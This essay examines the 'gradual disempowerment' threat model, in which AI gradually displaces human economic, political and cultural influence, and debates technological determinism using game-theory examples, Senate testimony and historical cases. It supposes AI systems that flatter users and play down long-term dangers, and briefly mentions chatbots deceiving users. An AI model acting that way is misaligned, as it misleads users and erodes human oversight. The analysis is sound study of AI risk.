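In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies pay people, and what those people buy determines much of what companies produce. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and, unless someone replaced that income, their influence as consumers.

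States need taxpayers, and also soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

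Harmful cultural ideas have been limited by their need for people to hold them. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and selected ideas, an ideology could survive without benefiting any human community.

These domains affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for fewer restrictions. A remedy in one domain can move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for that income, and the state has much less need of them.

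The loss of control could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people direct a shrinking share of the economy but may be richer than they are today. If it is absolute, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Ownership, votes and law

One objection to the third step is that much of people's influence doesn't come from work. Pensioners, for example, keep their property, vote and legal rights. In the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI replaced all workers, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easy to copy, so competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained.

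This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it does little to reassure people who own nothing. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own the capital and expects economic power to become highly concentrated, so humans would still control the economy, but only a minority of them.

Pensioners also live among workers, who are often their children and expect to grow old themselves. There has never been a society in which hardly anyone's work has economic value. Rentier states come closest, but they differ from one another. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

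Property and voting rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them, and formal power can outlast real power. British monarchs still appoint prime ministers but have long had no real choice of whom to appoint. But they lost their real power largely through civil war, revolution and the fear of both, so their history is a better precedent for losing power through open conflict than through quiet decline.

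### Consumers and culture

Competition can serve people well as long as they have money to spend. Davidson applies this to culture, arguing that even if AI produced most films, news and conversation, people would still choose among them. Those whose choices harmed them would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit and colleagues noted that culture also shapes what people want, which weakens this check. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. A ranking system can therefore alter the preferences that are supposed to keep it in check. But a shift in political opinion is very different from failing to notice that one's life is going badly. People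 also owned and ran the company that built the feed.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss if the AI is aligned and more competent than people. He has a point, because people who achieve more of their goals with help have more control, but they keep that control only if they can still change the goals and take the decisions back.

### Local control with a result nobody chose

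Davidson mainly objects that the scenario lacks a concrete mechanism. If every AI system does what its owner wants, it is unclear why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had lost power themselves. However, competition can produce an unwanted result even when the machines are perfectly obedient.

Suppose ten banks use AI to decide on loans. Each bank sets the rules for its own system, checks the results and can switch the system off. Each can also keep a team of loan officers who decide some cases by hand, for £2 million a year. If the AI systems failed, these officers could keep the whole sector lending by helping other banks or moving to them. Each team is therefore worth £0.5 million a year to each of the ten banks, or £5 million in total, but its own bank pays the full cost and gets only a tenth of the benefit.

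| Yearly result for one bank | The other nine keep their teams | The other nine cut their teams |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its team** | 10 × 0.5 − 2 = £3 million | 0.5 − 2 = −£1.5 million |
| **It cuts its team** | 9 × 0.5 = £4.5 million | £0 |

A bank is £1.5 million better off if it cuts its team, whatever the other banks do. If all ten cut their teams, nobody in the sector can lend without AI, and each bank is £3 million a year worse off than if they had all kept them. No single bank controls whether the sector could manage without AI, even though each controls its own lending. Better-aligned AI would not prevent this, because each system already does what its bank wants.

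Davidson points out that competition between a few leading players usually repeats, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose the banks agree that if one cuts its team, all the others will cut theirs the following year. A bank that breaks the agreement gains £1.5 million in the first year but loses £3 million in every later year, so it should keep its team. A regulator could also require the teams. But the agreement fails if banks can hide their cuts, or if a new bank without a team takes customers by offering cheaper loans. The competitive pressure to cut teams is real, but it is much stronger among many competitors who can't watch each other than among a few who can.

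Kulveit and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another. These companies would not need people as workers or customers, so they would have no commercial reason to protect people.

Davidson guesses that if people solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But when he tried to make the strongest case for this scenario, he found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who refuse own a shrinking share of the economy.

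One proposed remedy is to give everyone a personal AI representative. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that this would help only a little, because states and corporations also pursue their own goals. In the bank example, personal representatives could warn customers about the missing loan officers, but the banks would still have the same incentive to cut their teams unless enough customers moved their money or voters demanded a rule.

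### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. In these scenarios, feedback makes matters worse but never slows the process down, and society mostly looks on. As evidence of resistance, Jedlička cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

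Companies also correct themselves. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took 11. Service then got worse in unusual cases, the chief executive admitted the cuts had gone too far, and Klarna started hiring people again. This is the kind of feedback Jedlička has in mind. It worked because the company needed satisfied customers and could still find people able to do the job.

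Some of this resistance depends on leverage that AI might remove. Film studios bargained with screenwriters because they needed scripts. The Luddites had less leverage, because machines were already replacing them, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make revolts harder. But voters don't need to be useful workers to elect a government that restricts or taxes AI. That makes elections a better reason for optimism than strikes, as long as elections still decide policy.

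Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, uniform decline seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss of control. Jedlička warns that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another, because only societies that survived can look back on them. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and a government that suppressed it might come out stronger.

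### What would count as evidence

Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. To use that time, they would need to detect the loss of control while they could still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of economic output that go to labour and, separately, to AI, as well as the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They would also measure how much popular content comes from people and how complex laws become.

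These figures would measure how much AI does, not how much control people have lost. Labour's share of income could fall to 10% in a country where everyone owned shares in AI companies and elections mattered as much as ever. Testing whether people still achieve the goals they set would give more direct evidence. For example, political scientists could track whether policy becomes less likely to change when majority opinion does.

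They would need to start now, because if voters have little influence in 2035, that will be evidence of a loss only if they had more in 2026. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that policy already tends to favour the powerful.

Organisations could test whether they can take a task back. A bank could switch off its AI lending system for one day a year and count how many loans its staff decided correctly and on time. If the results got worse each year and experienced replacements became harder to hire, the bank would be losing control of its lending, however well the system performed.

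Researchers could test whether AI was the cause by comparing countries and industries that replaced people quickly with similar ones that did so slowly. If the theory is right, governments will become less responsive to voters first where they depend least on people's work and taxes, and attempts to reverse the change will fail more often there. If labour's share of income fell sharply in several countries and voters still got the policies they wanted on taxes, welfare and AI, that would be strong evidence against the third step of the argument.

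## Whether technological progress resembles a natural force

Any plan to reverse a loss of control assumes that people can still change the direction of technology. Many people doubt this and talk about technological progress as if it were a storm or a flood. But people have a good deal of control over some floods, so the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds.

### Five grades of control over nature

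Under the definition used so far, people control a natural process when they set a goal that depends on it, such as keeping a town dry, and reliably achieve that goal. This usually means predicting the process, shielding themselves from it, weakening it, redirecting it or eliminating it, rather than commanding it.

Predicting a natural disaster lets people get out of its way, though it doesn't change the disaster itself. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane several days ahead, which gives a coastal town time to evacuate. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after about two weeks, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow quickly. Earthquakes are much harder to predict. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. That estimate is useful for writing a building code but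 not for deciding whether to sleep at home on a given night. The agency had earlier made a more precise prediction for Parkfield, a village in California. It was 95% confident that a moderate earthquake would happen there by 1993, but the earthquake came in 2004.

The Dutch flood defences protect people from a sea that is still rising. In 1953 a storm and a spring tide breached the dykes in more than 150 places, killed 1,836 people and flooded about 150,000 hectares, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Dutch storm surge barriers* (2025). The country has since built six storm surge barriers. The government's Delta Programme aims to reduce everyone's yearly risk of dying in a flood to at most 1 in 100,000 by 2050. For the roughly 9 million people who live behind the main defences, this would still mean up to 90 deaths a year on average, probably with none in most years and a great many in a rare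 one. About 80% of them had this level of protection in 2020, but most of the defences do not yet meet the new standards. Meeting them may involve work on 2,000 kilometres of dykes, of which 219 are finished or judged safe.

Between 1962 and 1983, the American government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around a hurricane's calm centre. Water that was still liquid below freezing point was supposed to freeze around the particles and release heat. The heat would strengthen the outer clouds until a wider eyewall replaced the old one, and the winds would slow, much as a spinning skater does when she stretches her arms.

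NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, reports that the researchers seeded four hurricanes on eight days. Winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days, and the researchers blamed faulty seeding or unsuitable storms for the other four. Later observations of unseeded hurricanes suggested that the winds had fallen naturally, and that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work. According to the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction*, proving the idea would have taken several hundred experiments. With so few trials, and no failure counted against it, the method was bound to look promising. People can weaken some other natural dangers. Ski resorts, for example, use explosives to set off small avalanches before a large one builds up.

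In September 2022, NASA redirected an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The target, Dimorphos, is about 170 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. In 2026, NASA announced that the crash had also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun, by 0.15 seconds.

Over a century, that change would add up to about seven seconds. The Earth takes about seven minutes to move by its own diameter, so a shift that small would rarely turn a hit into a miss. But the spacecraft had to move both asteroids, which together have about 180 times the mass of Dimorphos, based on the densities in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026) and treating both as spheres. The same push on a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would shift its timing by about two minutes in ten years and 11 minutes in 50.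 Deflecting a dangerous asteroid would therefore require finding it decades ahead or sending something much heavier.

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. It killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, a figure Our World in Data takes from Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign. In 1959 it was present in 60 countries, according to the American Museum of Natural History. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The Center for Global Development puts the cost of the campaign from 1967 to 1979 at $23 million a year. Smallpox was an unusually easy target because it infected only humans and caused an obvious rash, and because vaccination gave immunity for years. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus.

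Smallpox and hurricanes are both natural, but people have eradicated smallpox and cannot noticeably weaken hurricanes. Whether people can control a natural process depends on how early they see it coming and whether they can change a part of it that affects the outcome.

### The same grades applied to technology

People could try to control the development of AI in the same five ways:

| Grade | In nature | In AI development |
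|---|---|---|
| **Predict** | Hurricanes a few days ahead, but not the date of an earthquake | Forecasting what new systems will be able to do |
| **Shield** | Dykes and storm surge barriers | Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks |
| **Weaken** | Avalanches, but not hurricanes | Slowing development with licences or limits on chips |
| **Redirect** | The orbit of Dimorphos | Funding or requiring safer designs |
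| **Eliminate** | Smallpox | Giving up a type of system everywhere |

Technological progress is also difficult to predict. At a July 2023 hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told senators that superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. This wide range is closer to an earthquake forecast than to a weather forecast. Bengio also guessed that the right rules could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but would not eliminate the risk because some people would ignore them.

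Shielding is the easiest grade to attempt, since a hospital can improve its security without anyone else's agreement. Elimination is the hardest, because ideas are easy to copy and withdrawing a published algorithm doesn't remove the copies people already have. But people can stop using a technology without forgetting how it works, just as smallpox stopped spreading while samples of the virus survived.

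### What technology has in common with natural forces

Nobody designed technology as a whole. Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* that software engineers have less influence over their products than they think, because their tools and programming languages shape what they build, and users and the surrounding culture determine what succeeds. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, in which Breton boatbuilders copied older fishing boats. A badly made boat sank before anyone could copy it, so good designs spread even if nobody understood why they were good.

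Lee concludes that people "never had control" over technology but can nudge it with incentives and penalties, much as small pushes can turn a supertanker. But if people could reliably steer technology this way, they would be in control of it. Lee's more useful point is that rules fail when they target the wrong part of the process. Privacy laws are based on the assumption that changing companies' behaviour will be enough, but people click through the notices and give their data away anyway. Educating users might work just as well.

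Technological progress resembles a natural force in that no single actor can stop it. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, told senators that AI algorithms are widely published and that software can cross the world "at the press of a button". No single country could have eradicated smallpox either, but countries did so together, with international donors paying $98 million and the countries where the disease was endemic paying $200 million. Dally similarly called for every major power to cooperate on rules for AI.

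Physics also limits technology. Chips need electricity and give off heat, and signals cannot travel faster than light. Some people claim that physics drives progress too. According to Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the Silicon Valley movement known as effective accelerationism argues from the second law of thermodynamics that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, is inevitable. That law rules out some machines, such as an engine that turns all its heat into work, but it doesn't determine which of the possible machines people will build.

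### What makes technology different

Unlike an asteroid, AI development would stop if companies ran out of money, chips, electricity or staff. At the July 2023 hearing, Stuart Russell said that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups. In a June 2026 statement on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that AI companies were borrowing "upwards of a trillion dollars" for data centres, chips and other infrastructure. If she is right, AI development also depends on lenders, who could decide to stop lending.

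Senate witnesses have disagreed about how far governments can exploit this dependence. Dally told the senators that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told them that hardware has many more bottlenecks than software, and that a very large fraction of chips pass through Taiwan at some stage. Nvidia has a reason to play down chokepoints, because export limits reduce its sales. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, argued that export controls are important for preserving America's advantages over China, and Chinese AI companies have described a shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. Amodei's account therefore looks more accurate for the most advanced systems, and Dally's for software that already exists. But these controls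 are meant to slow one competitor so that another stays ahead, whereas slowing everyone would require rivals to cooperate.

Law and argument can also change the course of technology, but not that of a hurricane. However, the companies that develop technology can lobby against regulation. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Bacteria also become resistant to antibiotics, but they evolve that resistance under exposure, whereas a company can fight a rule before it exists. But regulators can persuade or outvote their opponents, which a doctor treating an infection cannot do.

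Altman's objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing can stop AI, because vetting could be disastrous for the industry only if it had a large effect.

### Languages, markets and traffic jams

People make languages, markets and traffic jams, often without being able to control them. So the fact that people make technology does not show that they can control it.

Millions of speakers gradually dropped most of English's word endings over centuries. No one planned the change, and no speaker could have stopped it. Official bodies that try to keep out foreign words have had mixed results at best. But writing is easier to control than speech. In 1928 Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet, and newspapers had to switch within months. The government could do this because it controlled schools, printing and official documents.

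In a competitive market, a wheat farmer cannot set the price of wheat, although every farmer's decisions help to determine it. A government has some control because it can tax wheat, subsidise it or cap its price, but people respond to these measures in ways that limit their effect. For example, a price cap may encourage farmers to sell elsewhere. A government also can't make wheat plentiful after a bad harvest.

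Traffic jams can form even when nobody does anything unusual. In a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 drivers tried to circle a 230-metre track at a steady speed of about 30 km/h. Small differences in speed grew as each driver reacted to the car in front, and soon some cars had to stop. Each driver controlled a car and wanted to keep moving, but none could have cleared the jam alone. A city has more control over traffic than any one driver does. When Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth.

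In all three cases, individuals have little control over a result that they produce together. A body that can change the conditions for everyone has more control, if its rules cover the people whose actions matter and are hard to avoid. A national law on AI would resemble Stockholm's charge if developers had to stay in the country, and the price cap on wheat if they could move abroad.

### Talk of inevitability in the US Senate

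Technological progress depends on what people choose to do as well as on what is possible. The Apollo programme proved that people could walk on the moon, but after 1972 nobody did so for more than 50 years, mainly because governments chose not to pay for it. This counts against Altman's 2019 remark to the *New York Times*, cited in Obsolete, that "technology happens because it is possible". The essay Keep the Future Human calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". That is true of humanity as a whole, but an engineer at one of many competing companies may be unable to change the outcome.

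Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how such talk entered politics. The study covered six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach recorded each witness's affiliation, grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, and looked for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. Eight witnesses are listed simply as members of the tech industry, and five more had current or past ties to it.

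Leach found three shared assumptions: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. Dally said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Altman discussed when and how to release powerful AI, as if its arrival were settled. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach argues that believing AI's development is inevitable makes a legislator's job easier, and quotes the writer Michael Rothschild, who called opposing a natural phenomenon "a waste of time and mental energy".

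Leach also notices a contradiction. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that strict rules would hold it back. The witnesses could reply that strict American rules would only move development abroad, but even then the rules would affect who builds AI and how.

The study is good evidence that this language was common, but weaker evidence that it changed senators' minds, since they may have held the same view before the hearings. Leach also overstates how passive the language made senators. Blumenthal called AI's progress "an inexorable flow of development", but in the same opening statement he proposed a regulatory agency and licences for high-risk development. Two months later he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He and Senator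 Josh Hawley later introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Even Dally accepted licences for AI services in high-risk sectors, and assured senators that people would always decide how much power to give AI models.

Belief in inevitability seems to have changed the kind of control the senators considered. Blumenthal dismissed a pause but supported safeguards. The historian G. Pascal Zachary sees a similar pattern in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a force acting on society and proposes a 32-hour working week and public health insurance to protect people from its effects. In terms of the five grades, people who think they cannot weaken or redirect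 a technology can still shield themselves from it.

### How the belief can come true

A prediction that AI is coming can help bring it about. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei and finds that both present AGI as the next step in history. The paper draws on earlier research into how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises easier to keep. Barkett analysed only the texts, so the paper cannot show how much the essays influenced anyone.

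Fear can have the same effect. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and hinting that Germany was working on them. The letter helped start the American bomb programme. Zachary points out that Germany never made a sustained effort, so the United States built the bomb in a race against a rival that had barely started.

A simple example shows when such beliefs matter. Suppose two companies can each pause their research or race ahead. If both pause, each gains 10. If both race, each gains 4. If only one races, it gains 7 and the other gains nothing. A company that sees a probability *p* that its rival will pause can expect:

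- from pausing: 10*p*
- from racing: 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*

Pausing is better if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If both companies estimate *p* at 60%, both will pause. If claims that a race is inevitable lower their estimates to 50%, both will race, making the claims true even though both companies would have preferred to pause together.

The result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each company would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do, just as each bank in the earlier example did better by cutting its team. Optimism about a pause would then not help unless someone changed the payoffs, for example by fining companies that raced. People who call AI development inevitable may therefore be right about the incentives, but they are wrong to treat them as fixed.

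A false belief in control is also harmful. The Stormfury researchers spent years on a method that was unlikely to work. If a coastal city had relied on them to weaken a storm, it might have neglected its sea walls and evacuation plans. Similarly, a government that wrongly believed it could halt AI development might do too little to protect its hospitals and power grids.

Wrongly assuming that something can be controlled is an easier mistake to discover than wrongly assuming that it can't. Stormfury failed to weaken hurricanes, but the project's later observations helped show why. If everyone assumes that a technology is unstoppable, nobody tries to slow it, and they never find out whether they could have. This is a reason to try, but not to gamble on one drastic measure. A country that shut down all its AI research on its own might lose a position it could not regain, while a licensing rule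 for a few very large projects would be easier to repeal if it failed.

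## The argument that technological progress cannot be steered

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Politicians and executives who call AI unstoppable rarely defend the claim, but determinists defend it with evidence from the history of invention and war. Anyone who hopes to slow or redirect AI needs to answer their arguments.

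### Three separate claims

Determinists make up to three claims, which people often run together:

- Technology follows its own path, because what people invent next depends mainly on what is physically possible and what they have already invented.
- Technology shapes society, including how people work, fight and govern.
- Nobody steers the outcome.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on determinism and later joined Google DeepMind, gave examples in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Planners in Paris built straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. The streets shaped how Parisians could rebel, but the planners intended that effect. The political theorist Langdon Winner warned of a "sea of unintended consequences", in which nobody steers technology but its course isn't fixed either.

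In *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who remarked that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner (1967) revived the question in *Do Machines Make History?* He thought that inventions come in a roughly fixed sequence and influence how a society organises work. But he saw determinism as the problem of a particular age, in which markets had unleashed technical change before people had institutions that could guide it. The French thinker Jacques Ellul was more pessimistic. He thought people make choices, but under so much pressure to choose whatever works best that the choices are hardly their own. Winner wrote of technology as autonomous.

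A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, objected that "technology" is an abstraction. In the archives, they found people with ideas and interests arguing over designs. Early bicycles, for example, came in many shapes, and nobody knew which would become standard. Jedlička takes a middle position, arguing that determinism is useful for identifying hard constraints, such as the energy an AI system needs, but understates how much institutions and interests affect the path technology takes.

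### Competition as the mechanism

The constructivists had a point, because an abstraction cannot make anyone do anything. In 2015 Dafoe proposed a mechanism that needs only people and groups of people:

1. A new technology makes a new way of producing or fighting possible.
2. Most groups are free to ignore it.
3. One group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger.
4. The others have to copy that group, or they lose resources and territory to it.
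5. After long enough, most surviving societies use the technology, whether or not their members wanted it.

An old argument against determinism is that technology only opens a door. Dafoe's answer is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Competition can shape a society even during a long peace, because governments imagine a defeat and adopt new weapons to avoid it, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing aeroplanes. Competition also explains why a technology can spread without making people better off. Evidence suggests that farming spread even though it left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

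### Japan and the American steamships

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By 1853 the Tokugawa shoguns had ruled for 250 years. They had restricted contact with foreigners, kept the samurai at the top of society and brought gunmaking under central control. Dafoe goes too far in saying that the Japanese lost the technology altogether, since gunsmiths kept making matchlocks in smaller numbers. But Japanese weapons had fallen far behind.

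That year, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships moved against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

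Japan's rulers had chosen differently and kept to their choice for more than two centuries. The sea protected them, but they could continue only until a stronger power decided to stop them.

China complicates the case. Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* examines why Japan modernised its state and Qing China failed to. Both faced powerful foreign rivals, so pressure alone does not determine how a government responds. Dafoe's mechanism allows for this, since a society that fails to adapt loses ground to those that do. But someone who knew the theory in 1853 could have predicted only that old-fashioned states would be in trouble, not which of them would reform.

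### Long periods and single decisions

The mechanism is stronger over centuries than over years because small advantages compound. Suppose one country adopts a technology and grows by 2% a year, while an equally large neighbour refuses it and grows by 1%. After ten years the adopter's economy is only 10% larger, a gap the neighbour may accept to keep its way of life. After 100 years it is 2.7 times as large, and after 250 years almost 12 times. The neighbour has a real choice for several decades, but it can't safely count on having one for 250 years.

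This helps explain why researchers disagree. Dafoe noticed that those who study single decisions usually conclude that people choose how technology develops, while those who study centuries usually conclude that they don't. He compares the second group to someone who notices, before anyone knows about gravity, that the tides follow the moon. Scientists who study how wind and stones make waves could find no trace of the moon in a ripple, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, because each group can be right about the scale it studies.

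The mechanism has two other limits. It does not favor any one of several equally competitive designs, so people remain free to pick whichever they prefer. It also operates only when a rival can gain by adopting the technology. If every country that could build a system refused to, and each could check on the others, none would fall behind. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined and that culture has become more global, but adds that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences politics.

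### The Mechanize argument

A much stronger version of determinism comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain choosing a course. They compare it to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their argument has six steps:

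1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, which fixes the order of invention.
2. Once the requirements for an invention are in place, someone soon makes it. Independent inventors often reach the same result at the same time, and civilisations with no contact arrive at similar technologies.
3. People do not forgo a technology that offers large, quick advantages and has no substitute.
4. AI that can replace workers entirely is such a technology.
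5. Someone will therefore build it, and restraint can only delay this.
6. Its benefits far outweigh its costs, so people should hasten it.

The conclusion in step five is a forecast. Step six adds a judgement about what is good, which could be false even if the forecast is true.

### The order of inventions

Some inventions depend on others. Barnett and colleagues point out that people could not make telescopes before they could grind lenses. Such dependence rules out some orders of invention but can still leave many possible. Six unrelated inventions could arrive in 720 different orders. If they form two chains of three, and each invention after the first in a chain needs the one before it, 20 orders are left.

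Suppose one chain leads to more dangerous AI systems and the other to ways of containing them. The 20 orders include one in which all three safeguards arrive before the first dangerous system and one in which they all arrive after the last. Drago makes this point about computer security in *Technocalvinism*, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defence tools. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car.

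Determinists can reply that the two chains are usually connected. Engineers learn what protection people need by watching a technology fail, and researchers could hardly have studied how chatbots deceive their users before there were any chatbots. This rules out some of the favourable orders, but not all of them, because people can foresee some dangers. Anyone who had fallen from a fast carriage could have foreseen the need for a seat belt.

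### Simultaneous discovery

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, separate lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office. The sociologist Robert Merton believed that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

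These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that the inventions had to happen, because the inventors worked under the same conditions. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, and practical generators had recently made electricity cheap enough for a process like theirs to be useful in industry. Their success in the same year shows that the discovery was close in 1886, but not that those conditions had to arise.

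Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams are working on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any year. On average, the first solution would come after about 1.5 years. Once one team had succeeded, there would be a 61% chance that another would do so within the following year, so near-simultaneous discoveries would be common. If one team gave up, the expected date would move back by only about five weeks, but if funders supported one team instead of ten, the expected wait would be ten years. The discovery would therefore seem inevitable to any one inventor, even though funders could delay it by years.

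Applying their argument to AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly thinks that many advances in AI have a time window in which they are likely to happen. The basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before they were of much use, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, someone is likely to find what works.

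This is probably the determinists' best evidence about AI, but it also shows that the timing depends on people's decisions. Computing became cheap because people paid for decades of work on chips. Drago adds several other decisions that sped up AI. Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to support, since cheap computing would soon have drawn other teams to similar work. A few years seems a safer guess, though it can't be tested.

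### Civilisations that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The list leaves out the differences between the two sides. The Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago is unconvinced because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Other technologies appeared early and then disappeared. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the sky, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the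 recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

Determinists can answer that carts were of little use in Mexico's terrain, and that the wheel arrived in the end. Either answer may be true, but if determinists can call any unused invention inefficient for its place and say that any late one arrived eventually, no discovery about the past could contradict their theory. To be testable, the theory would have to state in advance how soon an invention should follow once people have what they need to make it. The two years for GPT-4 are a figure of this kind. A fair test would need hundreds more, for inventions listed by people who didn't know how long each had taken.

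The founders of Mechanize also cite an example from biology, the very similar eyes that octopuses and vertebrates evolved. But evolution also produces plenty of variety and depends heavily on chance. Zimmerman (2026), a venture investor writing in *Palladium*, recalls that the biologist Jerry Coyne made this objection to an earlier book about technology as a kind of evolution.

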